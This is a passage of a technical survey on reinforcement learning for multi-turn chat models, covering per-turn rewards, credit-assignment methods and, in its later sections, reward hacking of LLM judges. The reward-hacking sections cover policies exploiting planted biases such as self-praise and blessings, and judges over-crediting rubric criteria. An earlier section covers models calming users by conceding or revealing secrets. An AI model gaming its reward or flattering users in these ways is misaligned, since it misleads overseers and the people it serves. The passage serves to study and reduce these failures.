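$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if } x \text{ moved towards success} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{failure}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if } x \text{ moved towards failure} \end{cases}$$

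with limits of −1 and +1. A state that hasn't moved scores 0. In training, the outcome reward is the average of the scores for a and t.

Suppose a customer starts with a = 80 and t = 20. The success anchors are 40 for a and 50 for t, and the failure anchors are 100 for a and 0 for t. By the end, the customer is calmer, with a = 60, but trusts the assistant less, with t = 14. The score for a is (60 − 80)/(40 − 80), or +0.5. The score for t is −(14 − 20)/(0 − 20), or −0.3. The outcome reward is the average of the two scores, +0.1.

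The per-turn reward doesn't use the anchors. It is half the drop in a plus half the rise in t, divided by 100:

$$r_\tau = \frac{(t_\tau - a_\tau) - (t_{\tau-1} - a_{\tau-1})}{200}$$

A reply that lowers a by 6 and raises t by 4 therefore earns 0.05. The reward is again a change in potential, with Φ = (t − a)/200, so without discounting the rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. For the customer above, t − a rises from −60 to −46, so the total is 14/200, or +0.07.

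This total doesn't always favour the same conversation as the outcome reward. If the customer had ended at a = 40 and t = 0, fully calm but with no trust left, the per-turn rewards would add up to 0.10, more than before. The outcome reward would be 0, less than before, because the loss of trust reaches the failure anchor. Adding the per-turn rewards directly to the outcome reward would therefore shift the goal towards calming people at the expense of trust. The training method in *EIBench* avoids this by subtracting each conversation's average per-turn reward.

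### Agreement between simulators and people

To check the scores, the researchers tested 15 models with two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also asked 42 people to play the user. In each of 4,416 comparisons, a person talked to two unnamed models side by side and chose the one that handled the scenario better.

With each simulator's own model excluded, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simulators' rankings were closer to each other than to the human ranking, which suggests that the simulators share some preferences that people don't have.

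| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. People preferred the two Gemini models, which often spoke as if they and the user were facing the problem together. The simulators seem to have given this way of speaking less weight than people did.

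The correlation of 0.82 also depends heavily on the weakest models, which both Qwen3-Max and people placed near the bottom. Among the nine models Qwen3-Max ranked highest, excluding itself, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.35. Training compares replies from a single policy, which are usually closer in quality than replies from different models, and each per-turn reward depends on a single update.

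Zhang and colleagues compared single updates by having four judge models score the same replies. The average cosine similarity between the judges' three-number updates ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. This measure can be high even when judges divide credit differently. The updates (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3) have a similarity of 0.93, although the second gives three times as much credit for comfort and encouragement. In a sample conversation about learning to park, the judge gave (1, 1, 1) to 11 of the first 12 replies. Scores like these add up to steady progress but give very little information about which reply helped most.

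### Users who should hear no

A user's mood can improve because the model made a mistake, such as quoting the wrong fee or promising a refund that will never arrive. The simulated user cannot discover the mistake after the conversation ends, so it doesn't lower the reward.

The problem is clearest when the right answer is a refusal. In one *EIBench* scenario, the model plays a friend of Lin, who is furious with another friend, Sam, and wants the model to drop Sam from a weekend trip. The model's character knows that Sam's mother is in hospital but has promised not to tell anyone. Agreeing to drop Sam would probably calm Lin, and so might revealing the secret. Both would be wrong, but the score includes only Lin's anger and trust, not the effect on Sam or whether the model kept the promise.

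The anchors reduce this problem somewhat, because a good ending in these scenarios leaves the user partly dissatisfied and scores can't exceed +1. Giving in therefore can't earn a higher outcome reward than an excellent refusal, though it may be a much easier way to reach +1. The per-turn reward has no such limit and keeps rising until the user is perfectly content.

All 15 models scored below zero on scenarios where they had to hold a boundary. The researchers read some of the conversations and found rigid refusals and long, formulaic replies. But a low score could also come from a model that refuses well to a user who stays angry. In one example, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14 days. The untrained model repeats the policy and scores −0.81. The trained model asks what went wrong, reports the missing feature and offers a credit for the unused time,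 and it scores +0.38. This is a better conversation if the shop allows such credits, but the score would be the same if it didn't.

The human comparisons partly fill this gap, because people were asked to consider the scenario's goal as well as their own feelings. But the published human ranking combines all four kinds of scenario, so it doesn't show how well the simulators' scores match human judgement about refusals.

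The shaping theorem suggests a way to use mood without making it the goal. A trainer can put the boundary into the outcome reward, for example with a gate like the one Yu and colleagues used for essential criteria, and use mood only as a potential that returns to zero at the end. If the potential is the user's mood on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving in raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, the policy receives 0.7 for that turn and −0.9 when the conversation ends, which totals −0.2. A firm refusal that leaves the mood at 0.2 also totals −0.2, so only the outcome reward can favour one over the other. If the trainer also wants the refusal to be kind, the outcome reward has to include the final mood, but only for conversations that pass the gate. Plain GRPO would gain nothing from this potential, because it compares whole-conversation totals and every conversation in a group starts with the same mood. The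 potential can help only if the update treats each turn separately.

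## Turning per-turn rewards into training updates

Once a trainer has a reward for every turn, the simplest approach is to add them up and give GRPO the total, but then every turn gets the same advantage again. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions with GRPO, using one return per conversation. It points out that a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation then get equal credit. To treat them differently, the trainer needs a baseline for each turn, and a fair one is hard to find.

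### Different histories

GRPO's comparison is fair because all the replies in a group answer the same prompt. In conversation, this holds only for the first turn. Suppose several conversations start with the same complaint about a missing parcel. By turn 3, one customer is calmly choosing between a refund and a replacement, while another is threatening to leave. The assistant's third replies answer different messages, so a difference in reward may come from the customers rather than the replies.

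Suppose conversations like the calm one usually receive 0.9 from turn 3 onward, and conversations like the angry one receive 0.3. An ordinary reply to the calm customer receives 0.9, and a skilful reply to the angry one receives 0.5. Subtracting their mean of 0.7 gives the ordinary reply +0.2 and the skilful one −0.2, so training makes the skilful reply less likely. Subtracting the usual reward for each situation instead gives the ordinary reply 0 and the skilful one +0.2.

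This error adds noise to the updates without consistently biasing them. A baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the reply being evaluated, and the rewards in other conversations don't depend on this reply. If the same angry message came up many times, every reply to it would get a low advantage, but the skilful replies would get higher advantages than the rest, so training would shift probability toward them. In practice the exact history almost never recurs, so the noise has to average out over many different conversations.

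A trainer can reduce the noise by sampling several replies to each history, which multiplies the compute required. It can also train a network to predict the expected reward after each history, but the predictions can be wrong.

### Fresh samples at every turn

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* describes a method called MT-GRPO that samples a fresh group at every turn. At each turn before the last, the policy writes G replies to the same history, and normalising their rewards within that group gives an intermediate advantage, Aᴵ. Normalising the final rewards in the same way gives an outcome advantage, Aᴼ. In a conversation of K turns, the advantage of turn k is

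$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O$$

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later results. Suppose an agent searches and then answers, and α is 1. If its search was better than the group's average (+1) but its answer was worse (−1), the search gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the answer gets −1. GRPO with only the final reward would give both turns −1.

The method needs G^(K−1) rollouts, where G is the group size and K is the number of turns. With groups of eight, that is 8 rollouts for two turns, 512 for four and more than 2 million for eight. All the conversations in a group must also have the same number of turns, but real conversations end when the user is satisfied or gives up.

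The experiment with MT-GRPO avoided both problems by using exactly two turns. A 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. It matched the reference answer 50.1% of the time with MT-GRPO and 33.5% of the time with GRPO using the sum of the search and answer rewards. With only the final reward, GRPO scored zero, because the model stopped searching and rarely used the required format. In a separate experiment with up to four turns, GRPO with only the final reward got 56.0% on questions from the same dataset, so that collapse isn't typical and the 33.5% is the more informative comparison.

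An alternative that takes less compute is to branch at only a few points. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, uses a reference sequence of tool calls to define milestones. When a rollout reaches a milestone, the training system saves the dialogue and the database, then samples several continuations from there. With two milestones and eight continuations at each, a rollout needs 16 extra continuations, however long it is. This method suits tasks like booking a flight, where a developer knows the necessary steps in advance, but not conversations like comforting someone, for which nobody can write a reference sequence.

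Other methods find turns in different rollouts that started from the same state. This works in a simulated house, where many attempts pass through the same room. But Zhang and colleagues point out that emotional support conversations diverge after the first reply.

### Combining two imperfect comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' method, *MICA*, therefore compares turns with different histories, but in two ways. Its reward for a turn is the reduction in the user's distance from having every need met. The method uses these rewards as follows:

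1. For each turn, calculate the return, with later rewards discounted by 0.95 per turn.
2. Compare it with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations from that prompt.
3. Compare the turn's own reward with the rewards of all the turns in all those conversations.
4. Average the two results.

Each comparison subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so turn t of conversation i gets

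$$A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{R_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here R is the return and r is the turn's own reward. The mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t cover the returns at turn t, while μ and σ cover every turn's own reward in the group. Returns have a separate baseline at each turn because they include only the rest of the conversation, so they depended strongly on the turn number. The turns' own rewards showed no such trend, so they can all share one baseline. That baseline is also more reliable, because a group of four conversations has only four returns at each turn number but up to 60 rewards over 15 turns.

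For example, the distance goes from 10 to 8, 9, 5 and 2 in the earlier conversation, and from 10 to 9, 7, 7 and 6 in another conversation from the same prompt. The table leaves out the discount.

| Conversation and turn | Reward | Return | Return compared | Reward compared | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, turn 1 | +2 | 8 | +1 | +0.33 | +0.67 |
| First, turn 2 | −1 | 6 | +1 | −1.67 | −0.33 |
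| First, turn 3 | +4 | 7 | +1 | +1.67 | +1.33 |
| First, turn 4 | +3 | 3 | +1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Second, turn 1 | +1 | 4 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Second, turn 2 | +2 | 3 | −1 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Second, turn 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second, turn 4 | +1 | 1 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 |

GRPO would compare the totals of 8 and 4, and give +1 to every turn of the first conversation and −1 to every turn of the second. With *MICA*, the reply that upset the first user gets a negative advantage even though the conversation ended well, and the most helpful reply in the second conversation gets the smallest penalty of that conversation.

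Zhang and colleagues tested the method on EMPA, the set of 30 long emotional-support conversations. Their GRPO baseline used the sum of the same turn rewards. That sum depends only on where a conversation starts and ends, so it is in effect an outcome reward. Another baseline, a version of the REINFORCE++ algorithm, compared each turn's own reward with those of the whole training batch and ignored later turns. The scores are averages of three training runs.

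| Model | Untrained | GRPO with the total | Each turn's own reward | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Using each turn's own reward accounts for between 40% and 75% of the lead over GRPO, depending on the model. It's unclear which half of the formula matters more, because testing each half alone gave opposite results on two models. On Qwen3-8B, the training reward levelled off at about −10 with the turns' own rewards alone and about −15 with returns alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, it levelled off at about −5 with the turns' own rewards and about −3 with returns. The mixture did better than either half on both models, reaching about −5 on Qwen3-8B and about 0 on Qwen2.5-7B.

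The returns also make training more stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the size of the gradient peaked at 8.1 when training used only the turns' own rewards, but stayed below 2 with the mixture. The arithmetic of averages explains part of this. If each comparison has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is c, a mixture that gives one of them weight w has a variance of

$$1 - 2w(1-w)(1-c)$$

The mixture is least noisy when w is one half. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best results came from giving the returns a weight between 0.5 and 0.7, though they don't claim that the least noisy mixture must produce the best model.

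The gains don't seem to depend on one judge. Qwen3-235B scored replies during training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them in the test. Training with two other judges changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. The gains were much smaller on EQ-Bench, a more general test of emotional intelligence, where the largest model scored 75.7 with *MICA* and 74.6 with GRPO.

*MICA* needs no extra rollouts, but scoring every turn is slow. For the two smaller models, the judge took about half an hour per training step on eight GPUs. The GRPO baseline needed the same scores.

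### Centring the turn rewards

The training method in *EIBench*, called Centred Turn-Credit GRPO (CTC-GRPO), keeps GRPO's advantage for the final result and uses turn rewards only to adjust the credit within a conversation. These rewards measure how much each reply calmed the simulated user and increased their trust. The obvious approach would be to multiply each turn's reward r by a weight α and add it to the conversation's advantage A:

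$$A_\tau = A + \alpha \, r_\tau$$

Writing r̄ for the conversation's mean turn reward, the same formula becomes

$$A_\tau = \left(A + \alpha \, \bar{r}\right) + \alpha \left(r_\tau - \bar{r}\right)$$

The first bracket is the same for every turn. So adding the rewards directly also raises or lowers the whole conversation by αr̄, which changes how it compares with the rest of the group. CTC-GRPO removes this shift by subtracting the mean first:

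$$A_\tau = A + \alpha \left(r_\tau - \bar{r}\right)$$

The rewards' differences from their mean add up to zero, so the average advantage across the turns is still the conversation's advantage, A. Suppose A is 0.8, the weight is 15, and four turns have rewards of 0.02, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.02.

| Turn | Reward | Reward minus mean | Times 15 | Advantage with centring | Without centring |
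|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.04 | +0.02 | +0.30 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

Without centring, every advantage is 0.30 higher. If the same turns came from a conversation whose result was worse than the group's average, with an advantage of −0.2, the shift would raise its average advantage to +0.1 and training would reinforce it. The shift also depends on the conversation's length. If the same total improvement of 0.08 took eight turns instead of four, the mean reward would be 0.01 and the shift only 0.15.

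This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once most conversations leave the user happier, nearly all of them get a positive shift, including those that did worse than the rest of their group. In *EIBench*, the training run without centring began to decline soon after its average reward became positive, which fits this explanation.

CTC-GRPO also sets a lower bound of 0.1 on the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Outcome rewards of 0.30, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.32 then give advantages of −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1.

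The researchers removed each part in turn while training Qwen3-8B. The table gives average outcome scores multiplied by 100, so they can range from −100 to +100.

| Training method | All scenarios | Comforting a user | Holding a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −22.4 | −43.3 | −21.4 |
| Full CTC-GRPO | +22.4 | +43.5 | +0.2 |
| Without centring | +10.0 | +23.6 | −2.0 |
| Without turn rewards | −4.9 | −6.2 | −16.0 |
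| Without the lower bound | +14.4 | +30.2 | −11.1 |

The outcome reward alone raised the average by 17.5 points, and the turn rewards added another 27.3. Turn rewards had a net benefit even without centring. Each version had only one training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played no part in training, simulated the user, the fully trained model still improved from −23.7 to +16.6.

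The weight on turn rewards has to be large because outcome advantages are around 1 while centred turn rewards are around 0.01. Among weights of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the average score was highest at 10 to 15 and fell at 20, probably because the turn rewards then outweighed the final result.

Training slightly reduced scores on the 2025 AIME, from 70.0% to 67.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 69.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The test has 30 problems, so the drops equal about 0.6 and 1.1 problems. Scores on science questions, coding and following instructions changed by less than 2 points.

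*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) applies the same principle when there is no separate outcome reward. It scores each conversation by its mean turn reward and calculates the group's mean and standard deviation from these scores. Turns within a conversation can have different advantages, but their average equals the conversation's ordinary GRPO advantage.

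### Two limits of centring

CTC-GRPO's adjustment uses only a turn's immediate effect. If turn 2 in the example was a painful question that made the improvement at turn 3 possible, it still gets the lowest advantage of the four turns.

The later gain even increases the deduction for the question, because it raises the mean. If turn 3 had brought no improvement, the mean would have been 0.01 and the deduction 0.30 instead of 0.45. In general, a later gain of g in a conversation of T turns lowers the adjustment for each earlier turn by αg/T. The conversation's mean is not a true baseline, since it includes rewards that depend on the reply being evaluated. The better final result raises the advantage of the whole conversation, which may or may not make up for the deduction.

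An experiment in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* split each search conversation into single turns and trained on each one as an independent example. The model earned high rewards for its intermediate turns but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 44.7% when training kept the conversations whole. CTC-GRPO is less prone to this failure because it keeps the outcome advantage.

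The second limit is that replies differ in length. The centred terms sum to zero over turns, but many trainers average the update over tokens. If the replies in the example have 100, 20, 100 and 100 tokens, the average adjustment per token is +0.11, so part of the shift returns. If the painful question has 300 tokens and the other replies have 100 each, the average is −0.15. Subtracting a mean weighted by token count would fix this.

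In *EIBench*, the untrained model's replies grew from an average of 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth. By the end of training, the lengths were more even, peaking at about 130 characters at the third turn.

### Crediting progress still to come

A trainer can avoid the first limit by using returns in place of immediate rewards. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, did this on AppWorld, a set of tasks that an agent completes by operating simulated apps. In a typical task, the agent moves a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and turns off the other alarms. A program reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn, and the turn's reward is half the change in the fraction passed. The turn's advantage has two parts:

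- the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, scored on its final result and total progress
- the turn's return minus the mean return of all the turns in the group

Without discounting, the advantages of two neighbouring turns differ by exactly the reward of the earlier one. For example, reading the list of alarms passes no checks, so it gets the same advantage as the next turn, in which the agent changes an alarm. A preparatory step therefore gets credit for the progress that follows, but so does a useless step in the same position. Early turns in successful attempts also tend to get more credit than late ones, because more progress lies ahead of them. *MICA* corrects for this by comparing returns only at the same turn number.

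Ma and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that gave each attempt the same total score but omitted the second part of the advantage. This isolates the effect of crediting particular turns. Exact checks supply the rewards, so a judge's errors can't distort the comparison. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | GRPO with the final result | GRPO with progress in the total | Progress credited to turns |
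|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Adding progress to the total made little consistent difference, but crediting it to individual turns added another 2 to 6 points, and 2 to 5 points on a harder set of tasks that included apps the agent hadn't seen in training. Discounting the returns by 0.95 per turn, the same factor *MICA* uses, made attempts shorter but caused the agent to fail more of the hard tasks.

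### Learned values for turns and tokens

A critic that predicts the remaining return, as in PPO, gives every history its own baseline without extra rollouts. *Turn-PPO* (2025) makes one prediction per turn, and its case for a critic is partly that methods without one often need hand-tuned weights for turn credit. The surprise at turn k is

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(h_{k+1}) - V(h_k)$$

where V is the critic's prediction, h is the history before a turn and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the painful question, the question earns −0.1, and the prediction rises to 0.8 once the user has answered. Without discounting, the surprise is −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.2, so the question gets credit before the later gain arrives. If the critic hasn't learned that such answers help and still predicts 0.5, the surprise is −0.1 and training discourages the question.

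Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method in PPO, limits the damage from such errors by adding later surprises with decreasing weight:

$$A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}$$

With λ = 0, the advantage relies entirely on the critic's next prediction. Setting λ to 1 makes it the actual return minus the critic's first prediction, which is less sensitive to the critic's errors but noisier. For the search agent in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, adding a judge's turn rewards to PPO raised average accuracy on seven question sets by only 1.5 percentage points, from 43.2% to 44.7%.

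Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a critic to make predictions both before each reply and before each token within it. They calculate advantages separately for turns and tokens, then combine them for token j of turn k:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha \left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar{A}^{\text{token}}_k\right)$$

The bar marks the average over the reply's tokens. This is the same centring as in CTC-GRPO, but applied to tokens instead of turns. The turn's advantage sets the average for the reply, and the token advantages only redistribute credit within it. The terms do cancel over tokens here, but Chen and colleagues note that adjustments that add up to zero can still change the model, because each token has a different gradient. The same is true of the turn adjustments in CTC-GRPO.

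With the settings they used, every token in a reply has the same return, so centring removes the return from the token adjustment. This leaves the critic's average prediction during the reply minus its prediction just before the token. The adjustment therefore depends only on the critic's predictions and is no more reliable than they are.

A test of the combination used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The model completed 72.8% of tasks with centred token advantages and 55.0% with token advantages added directly. Token advantages alone gave 67.4%. Turn advantages alone gave 59.8%, or 68.0% when the critic learned only turn values. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the combination's lead of about 5 points over the best simpler version is less certain than the harm from adding token advantages directly.

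The next table gives the success rates of a 3-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle and a 7-billion-parameter model on all the other tasks.

| Task | GRPO | Best other method | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 77.6% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Online shopping | 66.1% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| Simulated science experiments | 38.1% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| Box-pushing puzzle, reward only for success | 28.7% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
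| Box-pushing puzzle, rewards along the way | 60.9% | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Turn-PPO was the best of the other methods on every task except shopping, where a method that compares turns starting from the same state did best. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore doesn't require token-level credit. Training with the critic still requires tuning. With the smaller model, raising the weight on token advantages from 1 to 3 cut success on household tasks from 91.9% to 79.8% but raised it on shopping from 59.7% to 73.8%.

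However, critics now need much less computing time. Chen and colleagues built a critic from only the first two of a model's 28 layers. On household tasks, this cut the critic's computing time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and its share of the total from about 26% to 4%. The smaller critic also led to a higher success rate.

These tasks are easier for a critic than open-ended conversation because the simulated worlds follow fixed rules and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. In emotional support, a critic would have to predict how a person will react, and it would learn from a judge's scores, including the judge's mistakes.

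## When the model learns to please the judge

A judge's score combines the quality of a reply with the judge's own biases and some random noise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where r_true is the true quality of reply y to prompt x, B is the combined effect of the biases and ε is the noise. The noise averages out over many replies but the bias doesn't, so a policy can raise its reward either by writing better replies or by writing whatever the judge overrates. An exact-match checker mostly closes the second route.

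Scoring every turn gives the policy more chances to exploit a judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds an undeserved 0.1 to anything that opens by praising the user. Praise then adds 0.1 if the judge scores the whole conversation once, but can add 0.8 in total if it scores each of eight turns. The policy may also learn the trick faster, because the extra reward goes to the turn that contains the praise and is no longer hidden by noise from the other turns. These figures are hypothetical. Most experiments on reward hacking score single replies, so they show how a policy exploits a judge but not how much per-turn scoring adds to the problem.

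### Better scores, worse answers

A rising score can mislead for two reasons. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, separates the two:

1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.
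2. Three models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between their scores and the training judge's comes from the judging.
3. The same three models compared answers without a rubric. If they now prefer a different answer, the rubric may have missed something.

Even before training, GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly in giving too much credit. On science answers, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. Training made this worse. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three outside models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.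 Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same rise in medicine.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer contained only some of the things the criterion required. In 35%, the judge inferred a point that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something only related to the requirement.

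Training with the weaker judge also hurt the policy's performance. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

However, a better judge couldn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the outside models used the rubric, they preferred the answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

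| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern, since 90.2% of their weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria against errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers to a prompt met more of the criteria that reward content, they tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims didn't rise,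 so the policy's added mistakes seem to come mainly from making more claims.

The 78.4% figure warrants some caution. The models judging without a rubric had instructions to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions favour the untrained model's shorter answers. No people compared the complete answers, and each configuration had only one training run. Still, all three outside models found the same losses in correctness, conciseness and relevance.

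### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows a reply's true quality. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment with one bias of their choosing. One judge model scores each reply against a rubric, without the chosen bias. A second judge adds 0.5 if it finds a planted feature. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track both parts. The four planted features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the reply itself and a fixed format.

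They date the start of hacking using the average gap between the total and clean scores and the share of high-scoring replies that use the trick. They smooth both signals and find the first step at which both pass their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step as the date, with the earliest and latest as a range. The gap is half the share of replies in which the second judge found the feature, so the date marks when the policy adopted the trick, which may come before any loss of quality.

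A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the judge in six of eight runs. The two exceptions were the runs testing blessings in instruction-following tasks and the fixed format in health questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

| Task | Planted bias | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
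| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Health questions | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good replies with its odds in other replies during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good replies and 10% of the rest contain it, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. In both tasks, the policy learned a trick sooner when the feature was more common in good replies, because training on real quality was already reinforcing it. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the pattern suggests that a chat model might first exaggerate habits that often accompany good replies, such as warmth.

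Hacking reduced the policy's gains from training. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bias towards particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bias towards blessings only to 43.2. The self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could tell from the training logs when hacking began, without seeing the clean scores. The agent compared early and late replies, formed a hypothesis about the trick, and narrowed down when it started. Its best version missed the reference starting points by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a single self-praising reply can look normal until someone compares it with earlier ones. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison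 doesn't measure false alarms.

### Changing the rubric during training

Shan and Shao describe rubric hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric. A natural remedy is to keep changing the rubric, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. All the replies in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

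Randomly dropping criteria is expected to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose a reply leads its group by 4 points and the trainer drops each criterion with probability one half. The lead then averages 2 points, whether it came from one criterion or from four worth 1 point each, but its standard deviation is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. A reply that is better in many ways therefore gets a steadier signal than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

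They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and checked progress every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on questions outside the training set. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
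| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline much more than it raised the peak. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its best with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to the end, so dropout is most useful when the trainer can't tell when to stop.

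The method needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades every criterion in one call. Dropping about 60% of the criteria was too much and lowered the late medical average to 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies did worse still, at 27.0, possibly because these were the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same shortcut and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped together only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested dropping similar criteria together, and report that average scores late in training were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout.

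Most of these results come from single training runs, and in the one comparison that was repeated, the results varied between runs. For a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, two runs with half the criteria dropped averaged 26.2 and 23.1, while training without dropout averaged 23.2, so one run gained 3 points and the other gained nothing. The 2.8-point advantage for dropping similar criteria together came from the same setting and depends on which of the repeated runs is used for comparison. The large gains on science questions are more convincing.

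### Attacking the rubric before training

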